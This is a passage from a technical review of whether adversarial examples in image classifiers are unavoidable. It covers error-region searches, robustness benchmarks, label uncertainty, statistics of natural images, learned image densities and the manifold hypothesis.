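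The family of sets has to be fairly simple, or the search will overfit the sample. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training pictures did not carry over to test pictures. For simpler families, they proved that the best value in the family converges to h if the number of pictures grows fast enough as the sets become more complex. For sets built from T boxes or balls, T⁴ pictures are enough.

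For ℓ∞ budgets, the error region was everything outside a set of boxes. The pictures with the closest neighbours were grouped into clusters, and each box enclosed one cluster. This kept errors away from the places where pictures are most common. For ℓ2 budgets, the error region was a union of balls, placed one at a time.

Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead. Enlarging a half-space gives another half-space, and the distance from an image to the boundary has a simple formula, so the search needs fewer images. They tried the principal directions of the data, and versions of them with each coordinate raised to a power to suit the ℓ∞ norm. For each direction, they placed the boundary so that a fraction α of the images lay beyond it.

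The table shows the share of test samples in the error region, followed by the share in it or within reach of it.

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues' method) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Gaussian, 784 dimensions, σ = 1 | 1 | 6.21% → 89.75% | 5.20% → 26.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
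| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The simulated Gaussian serves as a control because the exact answer is known. For an error region with 5% of the probability, the smallest possible share of points within reach of it is 25.95%, and half-spaces came close to this. For a region with 50%, the smallest possible share is 84.13%, and half-spaces gave 84.18%. The box method found no region of that size that left any sample out of reach.

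Boxes do badly here because a sample is safe only if it is far enough inside the box in every coordinate. To hold 95% of the samples, a box centred on the mean must extend about 4σ in each direction. With a budget of 1σ, a sample is then safe only if all 784 of its coordinates are within 3σ of the mean. Only about 11% of samples meet this condition. The other 89% or so can be moved into the error region, which is close to the box method's result.

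This control favours half-spaces, which are the best possible sets for a Gaussian. Other sets might do better on photographs, but only slightly. Enlarging a region cannot reduce the number of pictures in it, so for an error region containing 5.22% of CIFAR-10, the true minimum after enlarging by 8/255 must lie between 5.22% and about 6.28%, apart from sampling error.

The better search also overturned an earlier conclusion about MNIST. Madry and colleagues had trained a network with 1.2% ordinary error and 10.70% adversarial risk at a budget of 0.3. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was close to the best possible, because the box method gave an adversarial risk of 8.28% for a region of similar size. Using half-spaces instead of boxes reduced that 8.28% to 1.75%.

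### The best current classifiers

Intrinsic robustness is the highest adversarial robustness that any classifier with risk at least α could reach, and it equals 1 − h(α, ε). The half-space result therefore implies that CIFAR-10's intrinsic robustness at ε = 8/255 is at least about 93.7% for classifiers with around 5% error.

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, which had an adversarial risk of 52.96%. Classifiers have become much more robust since then. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, now lists that network at 44.04% robust accuracy and the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model at 73.71%.

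| Test | Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Vision transformer | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

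The vision transformer results come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and do not appear in RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10. The figures for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, come from RobustBench. The figures for MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). They may be slightly too high, because on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack designed for it.

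Bunzel also reports that the newest model in the rankings dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 model in first place. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this model on 300 million synthetic images.

At 8/255, the top-ranked model has an ordinary error of 6.3% and an adversarial risk of about 26%, while the vision transformer has 4.2% and 25%. The half-space for a 5.2% error rate lies between them in ordinary error, but only 6.3% of pictures are in it or within 8/255 of it. The gap in adversarial risk is smaller at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, where the vision transformer has a risk of about 14%, compared with 5.8% for the best measured error region.

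Part of the ℓ∞ gap may arise because benchmarks score altered pictures against their original labels. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the pictures AutoAttack altered no longer fitted their original labels. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. If this estimate is right, such pictures could account for up to about 10 of the top model's 26 percentage points of adversarial risk. The remaining 16 points would still be well above 6.3%.

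Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy improves with larger networks and with more and better synthetic data. They extrapolated from networks of up to 316 million parameters and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. These predictions apply to existing training methods, and a more efficient method could change them.

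### Robust error regions and learnable classifiers

Any set that a search finds gives an upper limit on h. A search that finds only fragile regions does not prove that the data are concentrated, because it may have missed a more robust one. Finding a robust region is much stronger evidence, because it shows that concentration does not force every classifier with that error rate to be fragile.

Given a robust error region, Prescott and colleagues define a classifier that is wrong inside the region and right everywhere else. Defining it requires the correct answer for every picture, which is what a learning method is meant to find. They leave open whether a learning method could produce such a classifier.

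This classifier's errors would also be unlike those of real classifiers. The leading principal direction of CIFAR-10 is roughly overall brightness, so a half-space along it contains about the brightest 5% of pictures. The classifier would get all of these wrong and every other picture right, however blurred or ambiguous.

The power law that allows such robust error regions also allows very fragile ones. For Gaussian greyscale pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel and a variance that falls as 1/k³, the standard deviation along a wave with k = 16 is about 0.04. If a classifier's errors were the 5% of pictures farthest out along that wave, an ℓ2 change of about 0.17 would reach an error from 99% of pictures. In the isotropic model with the same pixel variance, it would take a change of about 1. A classifier on correlated data can therefore be more robust than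 one on isotropic data, but it can also be more fragile if it relies on fine detail.

### Uncertain labels

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that h is a poor guide to what classifiers can achieve because it ignores labels. Randomly reassigning all the labels in CIFAR-10 would leave h unchanged but make the task impossible to learn.

In one example, the data form two equally common Gaussian clusters, and the correct label depends on which side of the midpoint an input lies. The most robust error region of a given size is provably a half-space on the far side of one cluster. When the region is small, its inputs are far from the boundary between the classes and all have the same label, so almost any learning method would classify them correctly. Learned classifiers are more likely to make mistakes near the boundary.

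Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions where people are also unsure of the answer. They measured the label uncertainty of a picture as

1 − (share of people who choose the official label) + (share who choose the most popular other label).

The result is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if people split evenly between it and another label, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The shares of people choosing each label came from CIFAR-10H, which records how different people labelled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

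More than 80% of the pictures had an uncertainty below 0.1, and the average was also below 0.1. Among the pictures that robust classifiers in RobustBench misclassified, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for robust error regions, but required the regions to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

With this requirement, the estimated intrinsic robustness at 8/255 fell from about 90% to about 82% for classifiers with 8% ordinary error. The most robust classifier at the time, which also had about 8% error, reached 66%.

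The requirement made less difference at a lower error rate. For regions of about 5%, it reduced the estimate from 92.4% to 91.0%, and the second figure varied by about one percentage point between trials. The effect was greater at a larger ℓ2 budget of 1.5, where the estimate fell from 91.8% to 82.9%.

Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most that one can hope for at 8% error, but the true limit could be higher. They searched only unions of balls or cubes, so they could have missed more robust regions that meet the same requirement. Even without the requirement, their search gave a lower estimate for CIFAR-10 than half-spaces did.

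The requirement also describes classifiers' errors only roughly. Because it applies to the average, a region can meet it by combining a few very ambiguous pictures with many clear ones, and a learned classifier might never make that combination of mistakes.

Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous pictures explain only a small part of the vulnerability. They let an adversarially trained classifier decline to answer on the 2% of test pictures with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy was 60.4% on the rest, compared with 59.5% on all pictures. Even if it had failed on every picture it skipped, its robust accuracy on the rest would have been only 60.7%. The most ambiguous pictures are therefore very often vulnerable, but they make up only a small share of the vulnerable pictures.

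### Pairing pictures from different classes

Another way to take labels into account is to look for pictures of different classes that an attacker can make identical, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) do in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. If two pictures of different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can change both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier must give that picture a single label, so under attack it will misclassify at least one of the two originals.

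The bound comes from forming as many such pairs as possible, using each picture at most once. If each class has 100 pictures and six such pairs can be formed, every classifier must fail on at least six of the 200 pictures, or 3%. For whole distributions, the problem is to match as much of one class's probability as possible with nearby probability of the other. This is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. If m is the largest share of probability that can be matched between two equally common classes, the adversarial risk is at least m/2, which is the best possible lower bound when any classifier is allowed.

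This bound also covers a classifier that makes no errors on unchanged images, which bounds based on the error region do not. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used optimal transport to derive more bounds of this kind, including some that depend on the geometry of each class in high dimensions.

The method has been less informative on real images at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Prescott and colleagues report that it finds almost no pairs at these budgets, so its lower bound on adversarial risk is close to zero. Like the half-space results, this gives no reason why CIFAR-10 classifiers must be fragile.

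But a small bound from a sample is weak evidence that the classes are separate. Suppose two classes had exactly the same isotropic Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with σ = 0.25. No classifier could do better than chance, even without an attack. But two random points would typically be almost 20 apart, so a search through a few thousand points would find no close pairs and give a bound of zero. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Bhagoji and colleagues did not establish how the result for a sample relates to that for the whole distribution.

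## How natural images depart from any Gaussian

A Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real photographs fits them much better than an isotropic one does, but samples from it look like clouds, with light and dark areas of every size and no edges or objects. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies rise at the same place. In a Gaussian with the same power-law spectrum as photographs, each wave has the right average strength, but the waves' positions are random and independent, so they almost never line up.

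The covariance does not capture this alignment. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe an experiment in which Ruderman turned every pixel in a set of greyscale photographs either black or white. The variance of a wave with k stripes fell as 1/k^1.81 in the original photographs and as 1/k^1.80 in the black-and-white versions. Pixels with only two values are far from Gaussian, so a power-law spectrum is not evidence that data are Gaussian.

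### Heavy-tailed filter responses

A filter computes a weighted sum of nearby pixel values. The simplest subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, which measures how sharply the brightness changes between them. If photographs followed a Gaussian distribution, every filter's responses would also be Gaussian, whether or not the pixels were correlated, because any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian.

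They are not. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) cites several measurements in which differences between neighbouring pixels roughly follow

p(s) ∝ exp(−|s/α|^β),

where α sets the width of the distribution and β its shape. A Gaussian has β = 2, but the measured value is near 1. *Shaping the distribution of neural responses with interneurons in a recurrent circuit* (2024) fits the same formula to the responses of an oriented filter on photographs from the Kodak collection, and both α and β vary from one photograph to another.

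With β = 1, about one response in 1,200 lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. Responses very close to zero are also more common. Smooth surfaces produce the many small responses, and object borders produce the few large ones.

Heavy tails can increase or decrease a classifier's robustness. Suppose a classifier makes errors exactly when one filter response, with standard deviation 1, exceeds a threshold. For an error rate of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 from the centre if the responses are Gaussian and 9.28 if β = 1, so rare errors can be about twice as far away. But if the classifier's boundary is at zero, 13% of the heavy-tailed responses lie within 0.1 of it, compared with 8% of Gaussian ones. Heavy tails also do not completely remove concentration of measure. The inputs Peter studied, which have independent Laplace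 coordinates (β = 1), still satisfy a weaker form of it.

### Clusters of strong responses

Filter responses in photographs are also far from independent. Where one filter responds strongly, its neighbours usually do too, even if the responses are uncorrelated. A Gaussian scale mixture describes this pattern. It models a group of neighbouring responses as

x = √z · u,

where u is Gaussian and z is a random positive number that the whole group shares. In a patch of sky z is small, and in foliage it is large.

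Suppose that 90% of regions are quiet, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10% are busy, with a standard deviation of 1. Within each region, neighbouring responses are Gaussian with mean zero and uncorrelated. A response then exceeds 1 in size about 3% of the time. If its neighbour exceeds 1 in size, the region is almost certainly busy, and the probability rises to 32%. Jointly Gaussian responses that are uncorrelated are also independent, so no joint Gaussian distribution can produce this dependence.

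The dependence between filter responses weakens with distance. *Mixtures of conditional Gaussian scale mixtures applied to multiscale image representations* (2011) compares the responses of one filter at two places in a photograph. The farther apart the places are, the more star-shaped the joint histogram becomes, because large responses at the two places coincide less often.

The features in a photograph depend on each other in more than their shared strength. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) built a model that represents each photograph as a sum of a few oriented features and learns which features tend to occur together. It learned to link features that lie along a common line, as the parts of a contour do. The model removed noise far better than a version that treated the features as independent,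 and almost as well as a standard diffusion network.

The same change by an attacker is larger relative to the natural variation in some parts of a picture than in others. In the example above, a change of 0.2 is two standard deviations in a quiet region but a fifth of one in a busy region. A Gaussian model with fixed variances must misjudge the relative size of the change in at least one of them. Relative size alone does not determine which regions are easier to attack, since that also depends on how the classifier uses them.

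### Contrast at different scales

Averaging usually makes data more Gaussian. Ruderman and Bialek tested this on photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, according to Batterman and Woodward. They took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness, averaged it over square blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels, and rescaled the averages to have the same variance. The histograms had the same heavy-tailed shape for all block sizes.

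If the pixels were independent, an average of 1,024 of them would be very close to normally distributed. In a photograph, a block of pixels often falls within a single object, so averaging cancels little of the variation. Objects come in all sizes, so larger blocks behave much like smaller ones. This invariance to scale is not exact. *Mixtures of conditional Gaussian scale mixtures applied to multiscale image representations* reports that a measure of the dependence between pixels decreased steadily across scales in another collection of images, by van Hateren.

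Natural images are not Gaussian, even after they are shrunk. This weakens the case for using Gaussian data in their place, which relies on sums of many pixels being close to normally distributed. But a score that combines many separate parts of a picture could still be nearly normal, so researchers have to check the scores of each classifier.

### The geometry of small patches

Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, looked at whole patches instead of single filter responses. They took 5,000 random patches of 3 by 3 pixels from each of 4,167 photographs and kept the 20% with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million patches. They subtracted each patch's average brightness, divided by its contrast, and changed coordinates to remove the correlations, which made each patch a point on a seven-dimensional sphere.

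If the patches were Gaussian, these points would cover the sphere almost evenly. Lee and colleagues divided the sphere into 17,520 cells and counted the points in each. Most patches fell in clusters or near curved surfaces of low dimension. One such surface is two-dimensional and consists of slightly blurred edges that vary only in angle and position.

They attribute this pattern mainly to occlusion. An object's pixels replace those of whatever is behind it instead of adding to them, so a patch that straddles the border shows two nearly uniform areas. Low-contrast regions looked closer to Gaussian. They also found clear differences between photographs and laser measurements of distance, although the responses of individual filters had similar distributions in both.

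In 2008, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues showed that the densest two-dimensional part of this space has the shape of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. Lecture slides from LTCC, a London training centre for doctoral students in mathematics, outline the evidence, which is that the most common patches form three circles. The main circle contains edges at every angle. Each of the other two crosses it twice and runs from patches with two areas, such as edges, to patches with three, such as bars.

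An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 hardly alters the shape of a strong edge, but in a plain area it can replace the existing pattern with almost any other. An attacker can therefore fill a picture with patches that are rare in photographs without changing how it looks. Classifiers may fail on these unfamiliar patches, but their rarity doesn't prove that classifiers will fail. Patches of nine pixels also don't determine how far apart whole pictures of different classes are.

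### From denoising to a log-probability

Until recently, nobody could estimate the probability density of whole photographs well enough to compare one picture with another. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, did this for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their method builds on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise:

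1. Take a picture x with d pixel values between 0 and 1, and add Gaussian noise of variance t to get a noisy picture y. The variance ranges from 10⁻⁹, which is invisible, to 1,000, which hides the picture completely.
2. Train a network to output a single number, U(y, t), which estimates minus the logarithm of the density of y among pictures with that much noise.
3. Match the slope of U as the picture changes. The correct slope is the average of (y − x)/t over all the clean pictures x that could have produced y. Learning it amounts to learning to remove noise.
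4. Match the slope of U as the noise level changes. The correct value is the average of d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) over the same clean pictures.
5. Fix the remaining constant. At the highest noise level, the noisy pictures are almost exactly Gaussian, so the average of U must be (d/2) ln(2πet).
6. Set t to 0. The log-probability of a clean picture x is then −U(x, 0).

Diffusion models normally use only the slope in step 3. Guth and colleagues showed why that is not enough, using an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The samples lie close to two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126. Almost none lie between them, so a network trained only on the slope could not learn how the densities on the two spheres compare. With enough noise, the two groups merge, so adding step 4 allowed the network to recover the true density.

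The true density of photographs is unknown, so the estimates were tested for whether they depend on the training pictures. ImageNet was split into two halves, and a separate network was trained on pictures from each. With few training pictures, the two networks' estimates differed widely. With 100,000 pictures each, the networks gave nearly the same log-probability to every picture in both training sets. The estimates for the most likely pictures needed the most training data to agree.

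This rules out estimates that depend mainly on which pictures a network has memorised, but not an error that both networks share because they have the same design. On new pictures, the method's average score was 3.36 bits per dimension, within the range of 2.99 to 3.81 for other recent methods. The score can change by half a bit or more depending on how researchers prepare the pictures and calculate it.

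### Likely and unlikely photographs

Guth and colleagues then calculated the log-probability of 50,000 greyscale test images of 4,096 pixels each. They report it in decibels per dimension, (10/d) log₁₀ p(x), so an extra 10 dB means the density is 10^4,096 times higher.

The values averaged 11.4 dB and spanned 34.4 dB, so the density at the most likely picture was about 10^14,000 times that at the least likely. In any Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, correlated or not, the standard deviation of this quantity is only 0.048 dB. For the curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to the photographs, it is about 4.1 dB, or 85 times as much.

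That curve is a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail towards high probabilities and usually describes the largest of many independent random numbers. If a picture consisted of many independent parts, its log-probability would be a sum of many independent terms and would follow a narrow normal distribution. The result therefore also contradicts models with independent, heavy-tailed filter responses. One simple model does produce a Gumbel distribution. It gives every direction of the picture vector the same probability and draws the vector's length from an exponential distribution. This is close to a Gaussian scale mixture with a single scale for the whole picture. The close fit between photographs and the curve remains unexplained.

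The pictures with the highest probability density show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of dense texture. Changing the brightness had little effect on the density, but raising the contrast lowered it. Textured pictures are still common in ImageNet because there are vastly more possible ones. The probability of a group of pictures is its density multiplied by its volume, and the larger volume of textured pictures nearly offsets their lower density.

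Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, trained a larger network on colour pictures and again found a spread close to a Gumbel distribution, but with a second peak near 38 dB. This peak consists of greyscale pictures in ImageNet. Their three colour values are equal at every pixel, so they occupy a tiny part of the space of colour pictures and have very high density there. Guth and colleagues had already noticed greyscale pictures among the most likely ones in CIFAR-10.

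These densities make one of the theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is useful only if ln U is below about 2πε², where U now means the highest density within a class. Even if U were only as high as the density of an average ImageNet picture, ln U would be about 10,750, and the ℓ2 budget ε would have to reach about 41, while the largest possible distance between two pictures of this size is 64. An error of 1.5 dB in the estimated density would hardly change this.

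### Local dimension

The same network can estimate how many independent directions the data vary in near a given picture. If nearby pictures vary in only k directions, a good denoiser can remove the noise in all the others, but it cannot tell noise from real variation in those k. Its average squared error is then about k times the noise variance t. Guth and colleagues therefore define the local dimension of the data around x as

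(1/t) × the average of ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the best estimate of x from a noisy copy.

For noise variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², the local dimension ranged from almost zero to almost 4,096 across pictures, and was lower for plain, likely pictures than for textured, unlikely ones. These variances include the scale of common attacks, since noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 has a variance of about 0.001.

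This complicates the manifold hypothesis, the idea that photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface, as well as results that need a single dimension for the data, such as Bubeck and Sellke's estimates of how large a robust network must be. Most small changes to a plain picture make it less like a photograph, while most small changes to a textured one produce another plausible picture. Which kind is easier to attack still depends on where the classifier's boundaries are.

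### Spread of log-probability and distance to errors

Guth and colleagues measured the concentration of log-probability, though they describe its broad spread as a lack of concentration of measure. The spread shows that photographs do not form one thin shell of almost equally likely points, but it does not determine how close most photographs must be to a classifier's errors.

In the mixture of two Gaussians, typical log-probabilities on the two spheres differ by 6 dB per dimension, so the mixture's log-probabilities are also broadly spread. Suppose a classifier misclassifies only the outermost 2% of points from the wider Gaussian, for an overall error rate of 1%. Every point on the inner sphere is then about 100 away from the nearest error, so the mixture as a whole is not concentrated.

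Suppose instead that the classifier is wrong on 1% of the points from each Gaussian. Each group is still concentrated on its own, so 99% of the narrower group lies within 4.65 of an error and 99% of the wider group within 18.6. Each distance is about 15% of the length of a typical point in that group. The data and the error rate are the same as before, but nearly every point is vulnerable to a fairly small change.

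Dividing every coordinate by 1,000 shifts all the log-probabilities by the same amount, so their spread is still 6 dB. But the whole mixture now fits within a distance of about 0.25, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can turn any typical point into any other. The spread of log-probabilities therefore contains no information about distances relative to the attacker's budget.

High-density paths between pictures also do not show that the data have no gaps. Guth and colleagues conclude that such a path connects any two pictures through a plain grey one, because lowering a photograph's contrast raises its probability. The density of the Gaussian mixture likewise rises all the way from the outer sphere to the centre, although almost no samples lie between the spheres.

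Counting the images near a chosen error region addresses the isoperimetric question more directly than measuring the spread of log-probabilities does. The half-spaces that Prescott and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 are therefore better evidence against the claim that vulnerability is unavoidable.

### Learned densities at the scale of an attack

The learned density is far too imprecise to calculate how much probability lies within ε of an error. Guth and colleagues estimate that their two networks differ by about 0.1 dB per dimension. This is small compared with the differences of around 10 dB between pictures, but in 4,096 dimensions it corresponds to a factor of 10^41 in the density. They estimate that predicting the frequency of a kind of picture to within 10% would require a precision of about 0.0002 dB.

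Resolution is less of a problem. Image files store brightness in steps of about 1/256, so the data contain no reliable information about noise variances below roughly 10⁻⁵, or a standard deviation of 0.003. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about ten times that standard deviation. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 4,096 pixels is 0.008 per pixel, only about 2.5 times that standard deviation.

Adversarial examples may also lie where the network had little training data. Guth and colleagues have no proof that their training method approximates the true density well, and they warn that its estimates away from the data may be unreliable. They trained with random noise, and Sutton and colleagues found that, for classifiers, random changes rarely reveal the directions an attacker would choose. Two networks could therefore agree on ordinary photographs and both be wrong about attacked ones.

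In one experiment, they changed ten pictures step by step in the direction that lowered the estimated log-probability fastest. The estimate for the most likely picture fell from 47.5 to 3.0 dB, and the picture acquired a regular geometric pattern. They did not limit the size of the change, so the experiment does not show what an attacker could do within the usual limit.

The relative order of ordinary pictures under the learned density is probably more reliable than their exact density values. In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) used this density to compare artificial training images with photographs. Because the raw values depend on the density network's calibration, they replaced each value with its rank among real photographs. They then trained networks on nine artificial collections. The more closely a collection's ranks matched those of photographs, the better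 its network's features worked for classifying ImageNet pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This result supports the broad differences in density between plain and textured pictures, but it does not test the density at the scale of an attack.

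## Whether images lie near a low-dimensional surface

Guth and colleagues found that the local dimension of the data varies greatly between photographs. Many researchers nevertheless assume that all photographs lie on or near a surface whose dimension, d, is far smaller than n, the number of coordinates in an input. If photographs do lie near such a surface, a small adversarial change could work by moving a photograph off it, to where training data do not constrain the classifier. This explanation does not need concentration of measure, so it could be right even where the concentration theorems do not apply.

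### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, such as a curve (d = 1) or a curved sheet (d = 2). The strict form of the manifold hypothesis, given in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024), is that all the probability of the data distribution lies on a d-dimensional manifold, with d smaller than n. Such a surface has no volume, so the data have no probability density in the ordinary sense. Looser forms let the dimension vary from place to place, or require only that most of the probability lies near the surface. In another version, described in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026), each class has a separate surface.

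Having a low dimension is different from having low variance in most directions. A Gaussian with the power-law spectrum of photographs has little variance in most directions, but it still fills all n dimensions. Pictures of a white dot on a black background, in contrast, can each be described by two numbers, the dot's coordinates. Dots in different places light up different pixels, so these pictures vary about equally in hundreds of directions.

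*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 principal directions hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The total variance is about 192, so images typically lie about √(0.05 × 192), or 3.1, from the flat surface that those directions span. An attack that moves an image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance covers much less than that. At the scale of the attack, the images therefore do not lie near this flat surface, though they could still lie near a curved one.

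Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list several arguments that images lie near a low-dimensional surface. Random pixels almost never form a photograph, a slightly deformed photograph is still plausible, and pictures compress well. These facts show that photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, but so do many full-dimensional distributions. Estimates of the dimension provide more direct evidence.

### Estimates from nearest neighbours

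If data lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r^d. Doubling r multiplies the number by 4 on a sheet and by about a million when d = 20. The distances to a point's nearest neighbours therefore contain information about d. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and K is the number of neighbours used, the standard estimate at that point is

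1 / [average of ln(T_K/T_j) over j = 1, …, K − 1].

In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) averaged the inverse of this estimate over many images and inverted the average.

| Dataset | Estimated dimension, K = 3 | K = 20 |
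|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 19 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

These numbers are far smaller than the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture, but the method underestimates high dimensions. Pope and colleagues tested it on pictures of dogs from a generator with 128 random inputs. They held some inputs fixed, so the true dimension could be no higher than the number left free. With 16 free inputs, the estimates ranged from 10.5 to 19.2, depending on K. With 64 free inputs they ranged from 20.0 to 32.3, and with all 128 free they were no higher.

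They also added random noise in 256 directions to CIFAR-10 pictures, which raises the true dimension to at least 256, but the estimates were between 20 and 28. An estimate of 26 for the original pictures is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds.

Estimates of the surface's dimension are limited mainly by a shortage of data. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighbouring images requires about a million times as many images. An estimate therefore describes the data at the scale of that distance, which is usually much larger than the change an attack makes to an image.

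Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimate gets much worse as the true dimension rises. They also find that even comparisons between estimates can mislead. The estimates usually rise in the early layers of ordinary neural networks, although these layers cannot increase the dimension of the data.

Diffusion models give higher estimates of dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, compared with 7 to 13 for MNIST in the table. Even 152 is far below the 784 pixels in a digit image, so most directions would still lead off the surface. But some textured photographs have a local dimension close to their number of pixels, so few directions lead off the surface there.

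### A linear classifier on a plane

Suppose the data vary in only two of 3,072 directions. One class is at +50 along the first direction and the other at −50, while the second direction is unrelated to the class. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x. Its weights w start as random numbers with variance 1/3,072, a common choice.

Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. These inputs are zero in the other 3,070 directions, so the weights there keep their initial values, which have a combined length of about 1. Suppose training stops with a weight of 0.1 in the first direction and zero in the second. Every training input then has a score of 5 in favour of the correct class.

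An attacker who stays in the plane must move an input by 50 to change the answer. An attacker who can leave the plane needs to move it by only

5/√(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 5,

and only 0.5 of this movement is along the plane. The classifier makes no errors on the data, but its boundary is ten times closer than it needs to be.

The vulnerability comes from the random starting weights, so training can remove it. If the starting weights were a tenth as large, the distance would be 35. A penalty on large weights also helps, because it shrinks the off-plane weights and no training input increases them again.

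The data do not have to lie exactly in the plane. If they also varied with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the other directions, the off-plane weights would typically change a score by only 0.01, too little to affect training much.

The example does not explain transferability, though. A second classifier trained from a different random start would have unrelated off-plane weights, so the change that fools the first would typically move the second one's score by only about 0.1, far short of the 5 needed.

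### Many directions off the surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a key source of vulnerability is the codimension, n − d, the difference between the dimension n of the input space and the dimension d of the surface. A robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the surface. These points form a tube that has n dimensions even if the surface has only a few.

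They consider a flat surface with training examples on a regular grid, dense enough that every point of the surface lies within ε of an example. Balls of radius ε around the examples then cover the whole surface, but they fill at most this share of the tube:

π^(d/2) × Γ((n − d)/2 + 1)/Γ(n/2 + 1) × (√d/2)^d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With n = 3,072 and d = 20, the share is about 10⁻²⁰. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. A point there is already almost ε from the surface, so it is more than ε from any example that is not almost directly below it.

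Adversarial training on these balls therefore leaves most of the tube without any guarantee of correct answers. But a network may still answer correctly outside the balls, and much of the robustness gained from adversarial training carries over to new pictures.

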